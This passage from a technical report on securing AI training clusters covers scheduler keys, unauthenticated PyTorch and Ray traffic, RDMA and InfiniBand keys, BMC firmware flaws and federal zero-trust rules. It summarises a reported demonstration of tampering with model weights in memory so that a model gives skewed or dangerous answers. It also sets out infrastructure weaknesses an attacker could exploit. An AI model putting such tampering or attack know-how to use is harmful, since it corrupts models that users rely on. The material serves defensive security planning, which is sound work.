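Schedulers can now start processes on nodes directly, so a training job has little need for SSH. Engineers may still log in to inspect a running job, and Slurm's pam_slurm_adopt module admits them only to nodes where they have a job. As Friedrich explained in *pam_slurm_adopt not working for all users* (2021), the module leaves authentication to SSH and then checks the user's permission. It still limits the damage from impersonation, because a node impersonating an engineer can reach only the nodes running that engineer's jobs. SSH can authenticate users with certificates in which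 a central authority names the user and sets an expiry time. Both the module and SSH certificates are mature, and sites can use them together.

### Training libraries

The software that connects a training job's processes has weaker protection than the scheduler that starts them. When a PyTorch job begins, one process typically opens a small data store on the network, and the others connect to it to find one another. Through this store they share an identifier, containing a network address and a random number, from NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective operations. The processes then connect directly to one another to set up the channels that will carry the gradients.

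PyTorch's distributed features include no authorization and send messages unencrypted, according to its security policy. Its developers warn there that anyone with access to the network can run code with the privileges of the user who started the job. NCCL's random number helps it reject stray connections but is a poor secret, because the store that distributes it has no access control. An attacker may therefore be able to reach the model in memory from an ordinary account elsewhere on the same network, without root or control of a node in the job.

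The developers give performance as the reason. This is a good reason on the channels that carry gradients, since encrypting 400 gigabits per second at every port takes special hardware, but a weaker one on the start-up channel, where each process sends little data. Suppose the store took one millisecond of processor time to verify a certificate from each of the 16,384 processes in the Llama 3 example. Verifying them all would take about 16 seconds on one processor core, or about one second on 16 cores. Connecting a job of that size already takes Meta 17 seconds.

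PyTorch can use TLS with Gloo, a communication library it uses mainly for data in ordinary memory, but GPU traffic normally goes through NCCL, which this option doesn't cover. The MPI standard leaves security to the launcher and the library. Xin Yuan of Florida State University presented CryptMPI, an encrypted version of MPI, at the 2023 NIST workshop, but it came out of research and is not a standard part of training systems. PyTorch has done more to secure saved files. Loading a checkpoint could once run code hidden inside it, but since version 2.6 PyTorch by default loads only numerical data and a limited set of other types.

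Most operators instead isolate each job on a network that other users cannot reach. Guo and colleagues report that MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives each user a "virtual private HPC", which hides other people's processes, files, network traffic and accelerators. This isolation can make an unauthenticated library acceptable, as long as something outside the job enforces it. If the node's own kernel enforces it, anyone with root access to the node can turn it off. A DPU, a network card with its own processor, can enforce it from outside the node's operating system.

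### Ray

Ray is a framework that runs Python functions on whichever nodes in a cluster have capacity. AI developers use it to prepare data and coordinate reinforcement learning. Ray is designed to run code that users submit, and for years it did so without authentication by default. Its developers told operators in the documentation to provide a safe network and send Ray only trusted code.

In 2023, a public vulnerability database listed this as a flaw, CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed the entry, arguing that Ray was unsuitable for use outside a strictly controlled network. That defense depends on what "controlled" means, because a firewall at the login node keeps outsiders away from Ray but doesn't stop another user or a hijacked node inside. In zero-trust terms, Anyscale had documented an implicit trust zone and left the operator responsible for keeping it small.

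Ray 2.52, released in late 2025, added optional token authentication. Once an administrator turns it on, each request must carry a secret shared by all parts of the Ray cluster. MUNGE also relies on a shared key, but its credentials identify a user, while Ray's token proves only that the sender has the token. Anyone with root access to a worker node can obtain it. Ray also has an older TLS option, which uses certificates for its components and encrypts traffic between them but slows Ray somewhat. An operator can further limit the damage from a compromise by creating a separate Ray cluster, with its own token, for every job.

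### Memory keys and fabric management

An RDMA card checks a 32-bit key before it writes to memory, and this key travels unencrypted with each request. The key protects well against programming errors, such as a write to a region the program never meant to share, but poorly against an attacker, who can learn it. The registered memory is often on the GPU, so it may contain weights and gradients.

Programs can reduce the exposure by registering less memory and canceling keys after use, though doing this often adds overhead that RDMA is designed to avoid. Some newer network cards can encrypt RDMA traffic on Ethernet, which hides the keys and lets the receiver reject packets from machines outside the connection. Neither measure protects against a compromised machine within the connection, because it already has the right key.

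Many training clusters use InfiniBand, a network fabric managed by a program called the subnet manager. This program assigns addresses, sets routes and divides the fabric into partitions. Each packet carries a 16-bit partition key, and network cards and switches can reject packets from other partitions. Operators often use these partitions to separate customers, so anyone who controls the subnet manager can alter that separation.

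A 64-bit management key protects the settings on each port. If the key is zero, a common default, the port accepts changes from any sender. This is convenient in a closed machine room, where the manager has to configure ports before any other software is running. But root on one node may then be able to send management messages that alter the fabric for everybody. Administrators can set a key, use a different one for each port, restrict which machines may act as the manager, and have the switches enforce partitions. These established features need careful configuration. Even then, the management key is a password sent with each message, so it gives no fresh proof of the sender's identity.

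### Firmware and management controllers

Everything described so far runs on top of firmware, the software built into a server's components. The most powerful firmware runs on the baseboard management controller (BMC). TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) describes the BMC as a small computer inside nearly every enterprise server, with its own operating system and network address. Administrators use it to restart or repair a machine whose main operating system has failed. The BMC therefore has to work independently of the main operating system, which means that system cannot supervise it.

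On many servers, root on the host can also send commands to the controller over an internal connection without a password. A single compromised node may expose its own controller and, if the management network is open between nodes, its neighbors' controllers. Operators usually reload a compromised node's software from a central image, and some clusters use diskless nodes that load a fresh system at every start, but neither method removes changes to the firmware.

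Security companies have found many flaws in these controllers. According to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, runZero disclosed more than a dozen in August 2026, in products from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. Its scans found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet and 120,000 on internal networks. runZero sells tools for finding such devices, and its figures count exposed controllers rather than successful attacks. In September, runZero's *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed ways to bypass authentication in OpenBMC, an open-source version of the firmware.

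The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalog of vulnerabilities with known exploitation provides better evidence that attackers use such flaws. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, reports that a flaw it disclosed in March 2025 became the first BMC vulnerability in the catalog. The flaw let a remote attacker bypass authentication in AMI MegaRAC, a BMC firmware common in data centers.

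On October 29, 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration, made in partnership with NVIDIA, of what such access could do to an AI model. The company's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), describes how compromised infrastructure could change a model's reasoning undetected by traditional security controls. According to the report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), a "sufficiently privileged component" can alter the weights once they are in host or GPU memory, after an operator has checked the model's files. The running model then differs from the verified file, which is still correct.

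何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, describes how the researchers remotely changed a model's weights to raise its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan, and how another altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said that such an attack could take less than a minute and that users would not notice. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, adds that the easiest target was the host machine, including its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers, so firmware was one route among several.

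Eclypsium sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protection could block this route. Both positions can be right. The demonstration shows that checking a file does not protect the copy in memory, but it assumes an attacker who already has high privileges and provides no estimate of how often attackers could gain them on a well-run cluster.

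The demonstration used models that were answering questions, but the same gap exists during training, when the weights change at every step and there is no fixed file to compare them with. Comparing copies of the model provides a partial check. In Upstage's run, six groups of nodes each held a complete copy, so an engineer could find a weight altered in only one group. This comparison would not reveal a false gradient, which changes all six copies equally.

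The main replacement for blind trust in firmware is attestation, which Techzine notes customers can request from a cloud provider. Many servers already support it, but operators need a list of correct firmware versions for every component, from the BMC to the network cards. Attestation at start-up also does not detect later changes in memory. Operators need memory protection against those changes, such as hardware limits on which memory each device can reach, or a trusted execution environment.

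The table sets out the main replacement for each layer and how ready it is.

| Layer | What the software assumes | Replacement | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Any machine with the shared key may speak for any user | Slurm keys that administrators can rotate; in Kubernetes, a certificate for each node and limits on what it can read | Both in use; Slurm's own option still shares keys across all hosts |
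| File system | The client reports the user's number truthfully | Kerberos; limits on which directories a node can mount; signed requests to object storage | Mature, but Kerberos is awkward for long jobs |
| SSH | A known node names the user truthfully | Short-lived certificates and a check that the user has a job on the node | Mature |
| PyTorch, NCCL and MPI | Only the job's own processes can reach its network | A separate network for each job; authentication and encryption in the library | Isolation is mature; library support is partial or experimental |
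| Ray | Everyone who can reach the cluster may run code | A shared token, TLS and a separate Ray cluster for each job | Token since late 2025, optional; TLS is older |
| RDMA | Whoever presents the memory key may use the memory | Encryption in the network card; shorter-lived keys | Available on some hardware |
| InfiniBand management | Only the real subnet manager sends management messages | Separate port keys, a list of permitted managers and partitions enforced by switches | Established, but depends on configuration |
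| Firmware and BMC | Components run the firmware their makers intended | Attestation, a closed management network and memory protection | Available, but hard to maintain for every component |

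## US federal zero-trust rules and national laboratory supercomputers

A series of orders since 2021 has required US federal agencies to adopt zero trust, so they have less freedom than a private company, which can leave its scheduler key shared and its training traffic unencrypted if it accepts the risk. These agencies include the Department of Energy (DOE), whose national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers. The orders mostly concern office staff, laptops and web applications, so the laboratories have had to work out what zero trust means for a machine with thousands of nodes. NIST published guidance for such machines in May 2026, and the draft of that guidance set aside several of zero trust's usual requirements.

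### Orders and deadlines

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021. It gave agencies 60 days to write plans for adopting zero trust, according to GovWin's *OMB Puts Federal Agencies on the Path to Zero Trust Cybersecurity* (2022).

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, added a deadline in January 2022. Its memorandum M-22-09, *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022), gave agencies until the end of fiscal year 2024, September 30, 2024, to meet a list of security goals. The memo applies to civilian agencies, including DOE. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) describes its goal as "a shared baseline of early zero trust maturity", so an agency that met every requirement on time would still have had years of work ahead. Contractors operate most of the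 national laboratories, and DOE passes its security requirements on to them through their contracts.

Separate rules cover national security systems, which handle classified information or serve military and intelligence work. National Security Memorandum 8, also from January 2022, extended the executive order's requirements to these systems, including the 60-day deadline for a zero-trust plan. It lets agency heads make exceptions for unique mission needs but has no general exception for supercomputers. Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, which design nuclear weapons, have both classified and unclassified supercomputers, so similar hardware at one site can fall under two sets of rules.

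The Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) has a later deadline. In *Zero Trust Sprint Update*, its chief zero-trust officer, Resnick (2025), said the department aims to have zero trust on all unclassified and secret networks before the end of fiscal year 2027 (September 30, 2027). Resnick's office has issued guidance for ordinary IT, industrial equipment and connected devices, and plans more for critical infrastructure and weapon systems. None of this guidance is specifically for supercomputers, but the target applies to whole networks, so it appears to include any supercomputer on one of them.

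That deadline still stood on December 3, 2026, when *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) covered a reported data breach at Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud-computing platform. The department's progress is harder to establish. Around the end of 2024, its components had completed 14% of the activities needed for the target, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. That figure is now old, but some basic parts were still missing in November 2026. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's shared IT, was looking for a company to build a prototype identity system. DISA calls this system the "critical first layer" of the architecture. Two weeks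 later, the agency's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, warned that the department could not move fast enough without a standard architecture, according to *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026).

### Where the civilian rules stand in late 2026

M-22-09's deadline passed more than two years ago, but the work continues. In July 2024, *Administration Cybersecurity Priorities for the FY 2026 Budget* (Young and Coker, 2024) set out what agencies should fund next. MeriTalk reported that this included continuing to move toward fully mature zero trust.

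The Trump administration has changed some related rules. In January 2026, OMB stopped requiring software suppliers to attest to secure development practices, though agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, according to the law firm alert *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate* (2026). In May, the White House replaced the previous administration's memo on security logs, according to CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*. Federal auditors still used the zero-trust guidance as their standard in November.

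Those auditors work for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to Congress. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) examined the zero-trust plans of 22 civilian agencies. By August 2026, five had addressed all the guidance GAO selected. The reasons agencies gave for falling short included limited staff and money. Bracken (2026), in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, adds that 13 agencies had documented how mature zero trust was on all their most important systems, six had done so partly and three not at all. The article's headline overstates GAO's finding, because GAO assessed plans, and an agency with a complete plan may still have much of the work to do.

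GAO addressed one of its 40 recommendations to DOE, advising it to fully identify the actors in its IT environment. NIST recommends this step before an organization moves to zero trust. DOE appears to have agreed, since Bracken does not list it among the four agencies that withheld agreement. The task is larger on a supercomputer than in an office because the actors include service accounts and running jobs as well as people. In a separate review, GAO listed another open recommendation, that DOE develop a cybersecurity risk management strategy.

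### What M-22-09 requires of a supercomputer

M-22-09's sections on identity, devices and networks do not exempt supercomputers, but a laboratory can meet most of these sections' firm requirements at the edge of the machine.

The memo requires staff, contractors and partners to log in with multi-factor authentication (MFA) that resists phishing, such as a smart card or a security key. One-time codes do not qualify, because a fake website can collect them. A laboratory can require a smart card or key at its login nodes, and the memo calls for identity systems that work with scripts and command-line tools, which is how people usually use a supercomputer. When granting access, agencies must also consider at least one fact about the user's device, such as whether its patches are current. This is harder when a university researcher logs in from a laptop that the laboratory does not manage.

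For devices, agencies must keep a full inventory and widely deploy endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, which watch each machine for signs of an intruder. Young accepts that "specialized systems, such as mainframes and connected devices" may have no compatible tool. These systems are still subject to zero trust and may need other defenses to make up for the missing tool. The description plausibly fits compute nodes, although the memo does not name them.

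The network rules give laboratories the most flexibility. Executive Order 14028 directs agencies to encrypt all data in transit, and M-22-09 requires them to encrypt and authenticate all traffic, including internal traffic, "as soon as practicable". But in the near term, M-22-09 focuses on DNS, which looks up the addresses of computers, and HTTP, which carries web traffic. Gradients that move between GPUs by RDMA use neither protocol. A web dashboard inside the cluster uses HTTP, so the laboratory must encrypt its traffic even if no outsider can reach the dashboard.

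Young also advises agencies to avoid long-lived keys that can decrypt traffic across the organization, because even a brief theft of such a key would defeat the encryption everywhere. The advice concerns equipment that inspects traffic, but the same reasoning applies to a scheduler key that every node holds.

Each agency must also plan how to isolate its applications and environments, so that an intruder in one cannot easily move to another. A laboratory could reasonably present its supercomputer as one isolated environment, which would meet this requirement without any boundaries between nodes.

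M-22-09 says that a zero-trust system should evaluate every request for access and be able to reassess any active session. If the risk rises, the system could ask the user to log in again, limit access or refuse it. This applies naturally to an engineer's login session, but the memo does not define a request inside a training job, where it could be anything from a packet to the whole job.

### NIST's overlay for supercomputers

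For more detailed rules, federal security staff use NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls. A control is a requirement such as "log out inactive users" or "protect data in transit". NIST groups the controls into baselines for systems of low, moderate and high importance. The moderate baseline has 287 controls. An overlay is a published set of adjustments that adapts a baseline to a particular kind of system.

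SP 800-234 is the overlay for high-performance computing. Its lead author, Guo, explained in *NIST HPC Security Working Group* (2024) why these machines need separate work. Supercomputers run different applications, serve different missions, and have their own security and compliance requirements. Their operators also tend to work in isolation and cannot share some sensitive information, so a solution found at one center may not reach another.

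NIST released the draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* on May 1, 2025, and extended the comment period to August 4, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*. The final version, released on May 4, 2026, keeps the moderate baseline and still tailors 60 controls (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). The passages discussed below come from the draft (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), and their final wording may differ.

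The draft adds one control to the baseline, a limit on how many interactive sessions a user may have open at once, bringing the total to 288. Of these, 228 apply without changes. Fifteen of the 17 authors come from outside NIST, mostly from national laboratories, the Defense Department's supercomputing program, NASA and universities. The draft therefore gives a good idea of what operators believe they can manage, though operators also have an interest in rules they can meet.

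The overlay does not exempt a laboratory from M-22-09. The draft states that it should not be read as overriding the authority of OMB's director, and that it does not apply to national security systems unless the responsible officials approve. Its reference list includes neither M-22-09 nor SP 800-207. Guo and colleagues adapted the ordinary federal controls and were not trying to define zero trust for supercomputers, but four passages in the draft conflict to some degree with NIST's zero-trust tenets.

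| What the draft says | SP 800-207 tenet | The authors' reason |
|---|---|---|
| For internal connections, the four zones count as "one unified system component" | Every data source and service is a resource to protect; access covers one resource for one session | A job's connections link authorized processes and stay inside the computing zone |
| After an MFA login, connections between nodes may do without MFA if the identity stays the same | Authentication continues after access begins | Centers should treat access within the machine as single sign-on where appropriate |
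| Encrypting internal traffic "may not be practical at this time" | All communication gets the same protection wherever it takes place | The nature of these systems may make it infeasible until hardware and software improve |
| The time before users must log in again "is often set to infinity" | Authentication continues after access begins | Repeated logins disrupt debugging, visualization, downloads and long-lived connections |

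### How far the concessions conflict with zero trust

#### One system component

The control behind the first passage normally requires an agency to authorize its internal connections, document each one and review whether it is still needed. This is impractical for a training job. In the Llama 3 example, about 1.2 million pairs of GPUs communicated and the job launched about nine times a day, which would mean documenting nearly 11 million connections a day. The only workable option is to authorize them as a single class.

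The draft also separates the zones. Only administrators may enter the management zone, through an approved gateway and preferably over a different network from the one users log in to. Users cannot log in to storage servers. The draft does not allow privileges in one zone to carry over automatically to another, and the interfaces between zones should enforce rules about what may pass.

Inside the computing zone, the main remaining boundary is the scheduler's assignment of nodes. This arrangement resembles the SP 800-207 variant in which one gateway guards a whole enclave. NIST's architecture therefore accommodates such a machine, but that variant has the largest implicit trust zone.

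#### One multi-factor login

The second concession is easier to defend, because no one is there to touch a security key when a program starts overnight. The draft attaches the condition that anyone who changes identity inside the machine should go through MFA again, and it allows organizations to require MFA at the entrance to each zone.

The weak point is the phrase "same identity". An attacker who uses a shared MUNGE key to submit a job as someone else bypasses the login screen and its prompt for a second factor. The condition protects the cluster only if the scheduler and file system can verify who is making a request.

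The draft is also looser than M-22-09 about outside users. It suggests that centers requiring federal smart cards might accept "alternate forms of MFA" from external users, but it does not say that these must resist phishing, as security keys do. M-22-09 requires phishing resistance for partners, so a one-time code would satisfy only the draft.

#### Unencrypted internal traffic

The third passage conflicts most directly with zero trust. Guo and colleagues suggest using private networks that outside traffic cannot reach instead of encryption, for example for MPI jobs. Such a network protects data by controlling who can connect, but everything already connected is trusted because of its location, which violates the second tenet.

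The reason is sound for the fabric, where each GPU may have a 400-gigabit link. But the passage covers all internal connections, many of which carry little data, such as scheduler messages and the start-up messages of PyTorch processes. Encrypting these channels would add much less overhead than encrypting gradients, so the draft's reason does not justify leaving them unencrypted.

The words "at this time" also limit the concession. Guo and colleagues expect that better hardware and software may make internal encryption feasible, and some network cards can already encrypt RDMA traffic. M-22-09's phrase "as soon as practicable" sets a similar limit. A laboratory that buys such cards for its next machine would struggle to argue that encryption is still impractical there, unless it had measured an unacceptable loss of speed.

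#### Sessions without an end

The remark about infinity describes common practice rather than recommending it. The formal guidance for the access and computing zones says only that centers should consider the control carefully. The draft is stricter for administrators. It calls for normal re-authentication in the management zone and requires centers to enforce it for administrators in the storage zone.

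The stated reasons apply to running programs more than to people. Since programs can keep running after an engineer's connection closes, a center could ask engineers to log in every morning without interrupting their running jobs. Daily logins would still disrupt some interactive work, such as a long download or a visualization that depends on an open connection.

Guo and colleagues mention a screen lock on the user's computer as a substitute. This stops a passerby from using an unattended laptop, but it does not stop an attacker who has hijacked the session from elsewhere or an employee the laboratory has just dismissed. For those cases, M-22-09 calls for systems that can reassess a session at any time. A session with no fixed end could meet that standard if the center could end it in response to a warning.

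### Other adjustments that affect training clusters

The draft's advice on logs conflicts with the tenets on monitoring equipment and gathering information. It lets centers record fewer kinds of events if they can tolerate the risk, because thousands of nodes may log the same event at once and the volume can slow the machine. Nodes without disks are another problem because they cannot keep their own records if the central logging service fails. When resources are short, the management zone gets the most detailed logs, followed in order by the access, storage and computing zones.

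That order suits an attack that begins with a stolen administrator's password better than it suits the theft of a model, because the weights are in the last two zones on the list. The draft's guidance is to allocate logging according to risk, though, so a training center could move storage higher. The guidance relies on a logging memo that the White House replaced in May 2026, the same month NIST published the final overlay.

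Guo and colleagues make another concession on storage, recommending that the storage zone require no additional authorization after a user gains initial access to the supercomputer. File permissions presumably still apply, but they offer little protection where the file server accepts the user IDs that nodes report without verifying them.

Some adjustments make more sense for a shared research machine than for a company's training cluster. The draft overlay says that a list of permitted programs may be impractical because researchers constantly write and install their own. It also limits integrity checks to system software, excluding software that users install. A cluster that runs one company's training code for months has far fewer programs, so its operator could list them and check each one before a job starts. The overlay allows organizations to tailor the controls further in this way.

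Other advice carries over well. If thousands of nodes are identical, scanning one may be enough, and if they are diskless, a center can scan the single image they all boot from. However, scanning the image would miss changes that an attacker made on a running node. The draft also requires centers to clear a user's data from a GPU before the next user gets it, a protection that office systems rarely need.

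Patching remains difficult because, as the draft notes, jobs may run past an organization's normal deadline for installing patches. The draft says this needs "special handling" but does not specify any. A training operator could install urgent patches when a job restarts after a failure, or save a checkpoint and stop the job to install them.

### What supercomputing centers report

Supercomputing centers regard the federal rules as applying to them. The organizers of a discussion at SC25, the main supercomputing conference of 2025, said federal mandates and the need to protect valuable research had made zero trust "a pressing reality" in their field. One organizer, Frank Indiviglio, works at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a civilian agency that runs supercomputers for weather and climate.

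The outline by Indiviglio and colleagues lists questions that centers were still debating. Besides how to authorize requests within a job, these included how to control access to parts of a shared data set of many petabytes without disrupting researchers' work, what to do with old scientific instruments that have no modern security functions, and how to add checks that researchers would barely notice. Indiviglio and colleagues invited centers to describe their current approaches, but the outline contains no results. Existing systems include Oak Ridge's service mesh, a layer of proxies that control traffic between services.

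*NIST 800-234*, by Guo, Lee and colleagues, lists a panel on the overlay at the same conference, with three of the overlay's authors and Lowell Wofford of Amazon Web Services. A cloud company has reason to be interested, because the government now wants to connect its supercomputers to commercial clouds.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a DOE program to join the national laboratories' computers, data and instruments into one system for AI research. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. DOE's *About the Genesis Mission* describes a platform that will connect supercomputers, AI systems and quantum computers with scientific instruments and train AI models on the laboratories' data. All 17 national laboratories take part, as does a consortium of companies and universities whose members intend to contribute computing power, expertise or access to their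 AI models. One team handles links with other agencies and allied countries.

Oak Ridge is building one part, the American Science Cloud, under Gina Tourassi, who runs the laboratory's computing directorate. In an interview summarized in GovCIO Media & Research's *Oak Ridge National Lab Advances AI Infrastructure for Genesis Mission*, she described cultural and technical barriers to connecting the laboratories and discussed Oak Ridge's partnerships with commercial cloud providers.

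These connections weaken the argument for the overlay's concessions. The draft can treat a supercomputer as one component because it assumes a clear boundary, with outside connections entering through the access zone. A job split between a laboratory and a commercial cloud sends traffic across that boundary. The operator has to encrypt that traffic because the draft does not exempt external connections from encryption. A private network inside the laboratory cannot replace encryption on a link to another organization's data center.

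The draft also says that a supercomputer shared by several organizations may need its own overlay. It adds that supercomputing centers tend to be "far more permissive" about connections with external systems than the rest of their organization. This permissiveness becomes riskier as more organizations connect.

In June 2026, a month after NIST published the final overlay, Ian Lee, one of its authors, argued in *The Genesis Mission has a security problem* that security was falling behind the program. Lee directs advanced computing solutions at ShorePoint, a security contractor, and helped organize the SC25 discussion. Lee supports the mission but says the security of federal supercomputers was not designed for this degree of connection. Operators traditionally kept these machines in closed enclaves or cut them off from other networks entirely, admitted a small group of vetted researchers,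 and prioritized speed. Lee considers that trade-off reasonable for its time.

Lee identifies four gaps. The first is identity across organizations, when one job may use a laboratory's supercomputer, a commercial cloud and data shared with outside partners. Lee calls this problem solved in ordinary corporate IT but "almost entirely unsolved" in federal supercomputing. The second is the software supply chain, where a tampered container image (a package with a program and everything it needs to run) could run on a sensitive machine. Third, centers lack the data, models of normal behavior and analysts to notice unusual account activity, and the program will bring in many more users. Fourth, guidance has not caught up with AI training at this scale. Lee asks for controls built around actual workloads instead of "enterprise IT frameworks with HPC labels bolted on".

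The last complaint is surprising because Lee is also an author of the overlay, which starts from the general federal baseline and leaves most of its controls unchanged. Lee does not mention the overlay by name. The two positions are compatible, since an adapted baseline can help a single center even if it doesn't specify how several organizations should share a job.

Lee's employer could profit from the assessments and monitoring that the article recommends. The article also reports no intrusion into a Genesis system and gives no measurements of the gaps, so it is best read as an informed practitioner's judgment. Its account of the identity problem is consistent with GAO's independent finding that DOE had not fully identified the actors in its systems. The problem is also on the SC25 agenda, but Lee helped write that agenda. Calling the problem "unsolved" is too strong outside the United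 States, since Isambard-AI in Britain has a single login for users from many institutions.

DOE's published material describes goals more than plans. In its presentation, DOE promises a "secure, AI-ready architecture" but does not explain how the platform would verify a user from another organization, separate one partner's work from another's, or divide responsibility after a breach. The laboratories' five teams cover data, infrastructure, models, scientific challenges and partnerships. None has security in its title, though the infrastructure team may well be responsible for it. The executive order that launched the mission does require the platform to meet federal cybersecurity standards, and directs DOE to set such standards for outside collaborators. To apply them, DOE will need the list of actors that GAO asked for, which will have to include the company staff, researchers from more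 institutions and AI agents that the mission is adding.

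## Where access decisions can be made and enforced in a cluster

A list of actors, such as the one GAO told DOE to complete, provides protection only when some component checks requests against it. A training cluster has seven main places where this check can happen, from the gateway where engineers log in to the switches that connect the nodes. These places differ in what activity is visible from them, how fast the check must run, and who could tamper with it.

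### Enforcement points from the outside in

The login gateway is the best place to check a person, because the engineer is there to touch a security key and will accept a wait of a few seconds. Jobs don't depend on the gateway once they have started, so they keep running through a gateway outage. For the same reason, locking an engineer out at the gateway doesn't stop jobs they have already submitted.

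Many clusters also have a programming interface (API) through which programs submit jobs, cancel them or read their logs. A login gateway typically gives a user a whole command line, whereas an API server can allow one command and refuse another, so the API is a good place to restrict an AI agent that manages jobs for an engineer. Other controls may also depend on the API. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues, 2025) presents a design that gives each job on a Kubernetes cluster its own isolated network. The design assumes that users cannot edit the records that assign jobs to networks, since a user who could might join somebody else's network.

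The scheduler has the most information about the cluster as a whole. When it launches a job, it has the owner's name, the job description, the list of assigned nodes and a record of all other running jobs, and it can spend several seconds on checks. Its weakness is authentication. If an attacker uses a shared scheduler key to impersonate a user, the scheduler applies that user's permissions to the attacker's request.

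The storage server handles every request for a file, so it can refuse a node that requests another job's checkpoints. An attacker on a compute node can't change the server's rules, but can send false user IDs if the file system accepts them without proof. If the server fails, jobs stall at their next read or write. The Solar Open run saved checkpoints more than two hours apart, so a short outage between them might have gone unnoticed.

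The node's operating system can observe more than any other component, including which program opened a file or a connection. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory uses this visibility to keep users apart. The scheduler gives each compute node to one user at a time. Because the operating system already hid other users' programs, a Slurm flaw that became known in 2020 was effectively harmless there.

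The laboratory also wrote a firewall whose rules are based on users instead of addresses and ports. As *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (2016) explains, it allows a connection if the same user runs both programs, the connecting user belongs to the receiving program's main group, or an administrator has exempted one of the two. This suits researchers, who constantly write programs that no administrator could list in advance. But the receiving node has to get the connecting user's name from the other node, where someone with root access could falsify it.

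The firewall filters ordinary network traffic but not RDMA, which bypasses the kernel that applies the firewall's rules. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026) notes that Kubernetes network policies also have no effect on RDMA traffic over Slingshot, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's fabric for supercomputers.

RDMA traffic still has to pass through a network card and usually a switch. Both can filter packets at full speed, but neither can identify the person behind a packet. On InfiniBand, the fabric manager decides which ports belong to which partition. NVIDIA's *Configuring InfiniBand Partitions* explains that a misconfigured host cannot bypass the partitions, because the fabric enforces them. But ports normally share a default partition, so administrators have to make them "limited" members of it to stop them from exchanging traffic with one another.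 NVIDIA now offers preset profiles that configure partitions and management keys in one step, which it says takes minutes instead of the hours or days required to do it manually.

An operator may have to isolate jobs on three networks separately, because rules on one don't apply to the other two. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* lists separate controls for Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink, which connects GPUs in different servers in NVIDIA's newer racks.

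| Enforcement point | What it can observe | Whose identity it can check | Time available | Who could tamper with it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login gateway | Logins and the user's device | A person, with MFA | Seconds | Its administrators; attackers who exploit its software | No new logins; jobs continue |
| API server | Individual commands | A person, program or AI agent | A fraction of a second | Its administrators | No new commands; jobs usually continue |
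| Scheduler | Job descriptions and all assigned nodes | The job's owner, if its authentication is sound | Seconds to minutes | Cluster administrators; anyone who takes over the controller | No new jobs; running ones usually continue |
| Storage server | Every file request | A node, plus a user number or ticket | Milliseconds | Storage administrators | Jobs stall at the next read or write |
| Node operating system | Programs, files and ordinary connections | A local user and program | Microseconds | Anyone with root on the node | The node stops, or its checks vanish unnoticed |
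| DPU | Traffic that passes through it | The node and its current tenant or job | Nanoseconds per packet | Whoever controls its firmware or its controller | The node loses that network |
| Switch and fabric manager | Ports, addresses and partition labels | A port or network card | Nanoseconds per packet; seconds or more to change a rule | Fabric administrators; anyone with the management keys | A dead switch cuts off nodes; a dead manager mainly prevents changes |

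### The scheduler's allocation as the policy decision

When a scheduler assigns nodes to a job, it establishes whose job it is, which machines it may use and for how long. That is most of what an access rule needs, so the other components can enforce the scheduler's decision instead of making their own. In NIST's terms, the scheduler becomes the policy engine, the software that distributes its rules becomes the policy administrator, and the network cards, switches and storage servers become enforcement points. This requires one decision per job, which even a very large cluster can handle.

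Schedulers normally allocate nodes based on priorities, quotas and which nodes are free. For an allocation to count as an access decision, the scheduler also has to check that the account is still active, that its owner may use the requested data, and that the nodes have passed attestation. It can query other services for this information before it launches the job.

### One job from submission to cleanup

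Flux, the scheduler on Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer, can turn an allocation into network rules in this way. Flux's *Slingshot Interconnect* describes most of the following sequence:

1. An engineer logs in and submits a job that needs two nodes. The scheduler verifies who submitted it.
2. Flux assigns the nodes and reserves a network number for the job, typically between 1,024 and 65,535, that no other job holds.
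3. Before the job starts, a script with root privileges creates an entry on every Slingshot card in the two nodes. The entry lets only the job's owner use that number.
4. The job's programs request access from the card's driver. The driver compares their user ID with the entry and, if they match, gives them a direct connection to the card.
5. The job runs, and every RDMA message carries the number.
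6. When the job ends, another script deletes the entries, and Flux releases the number for reuse.

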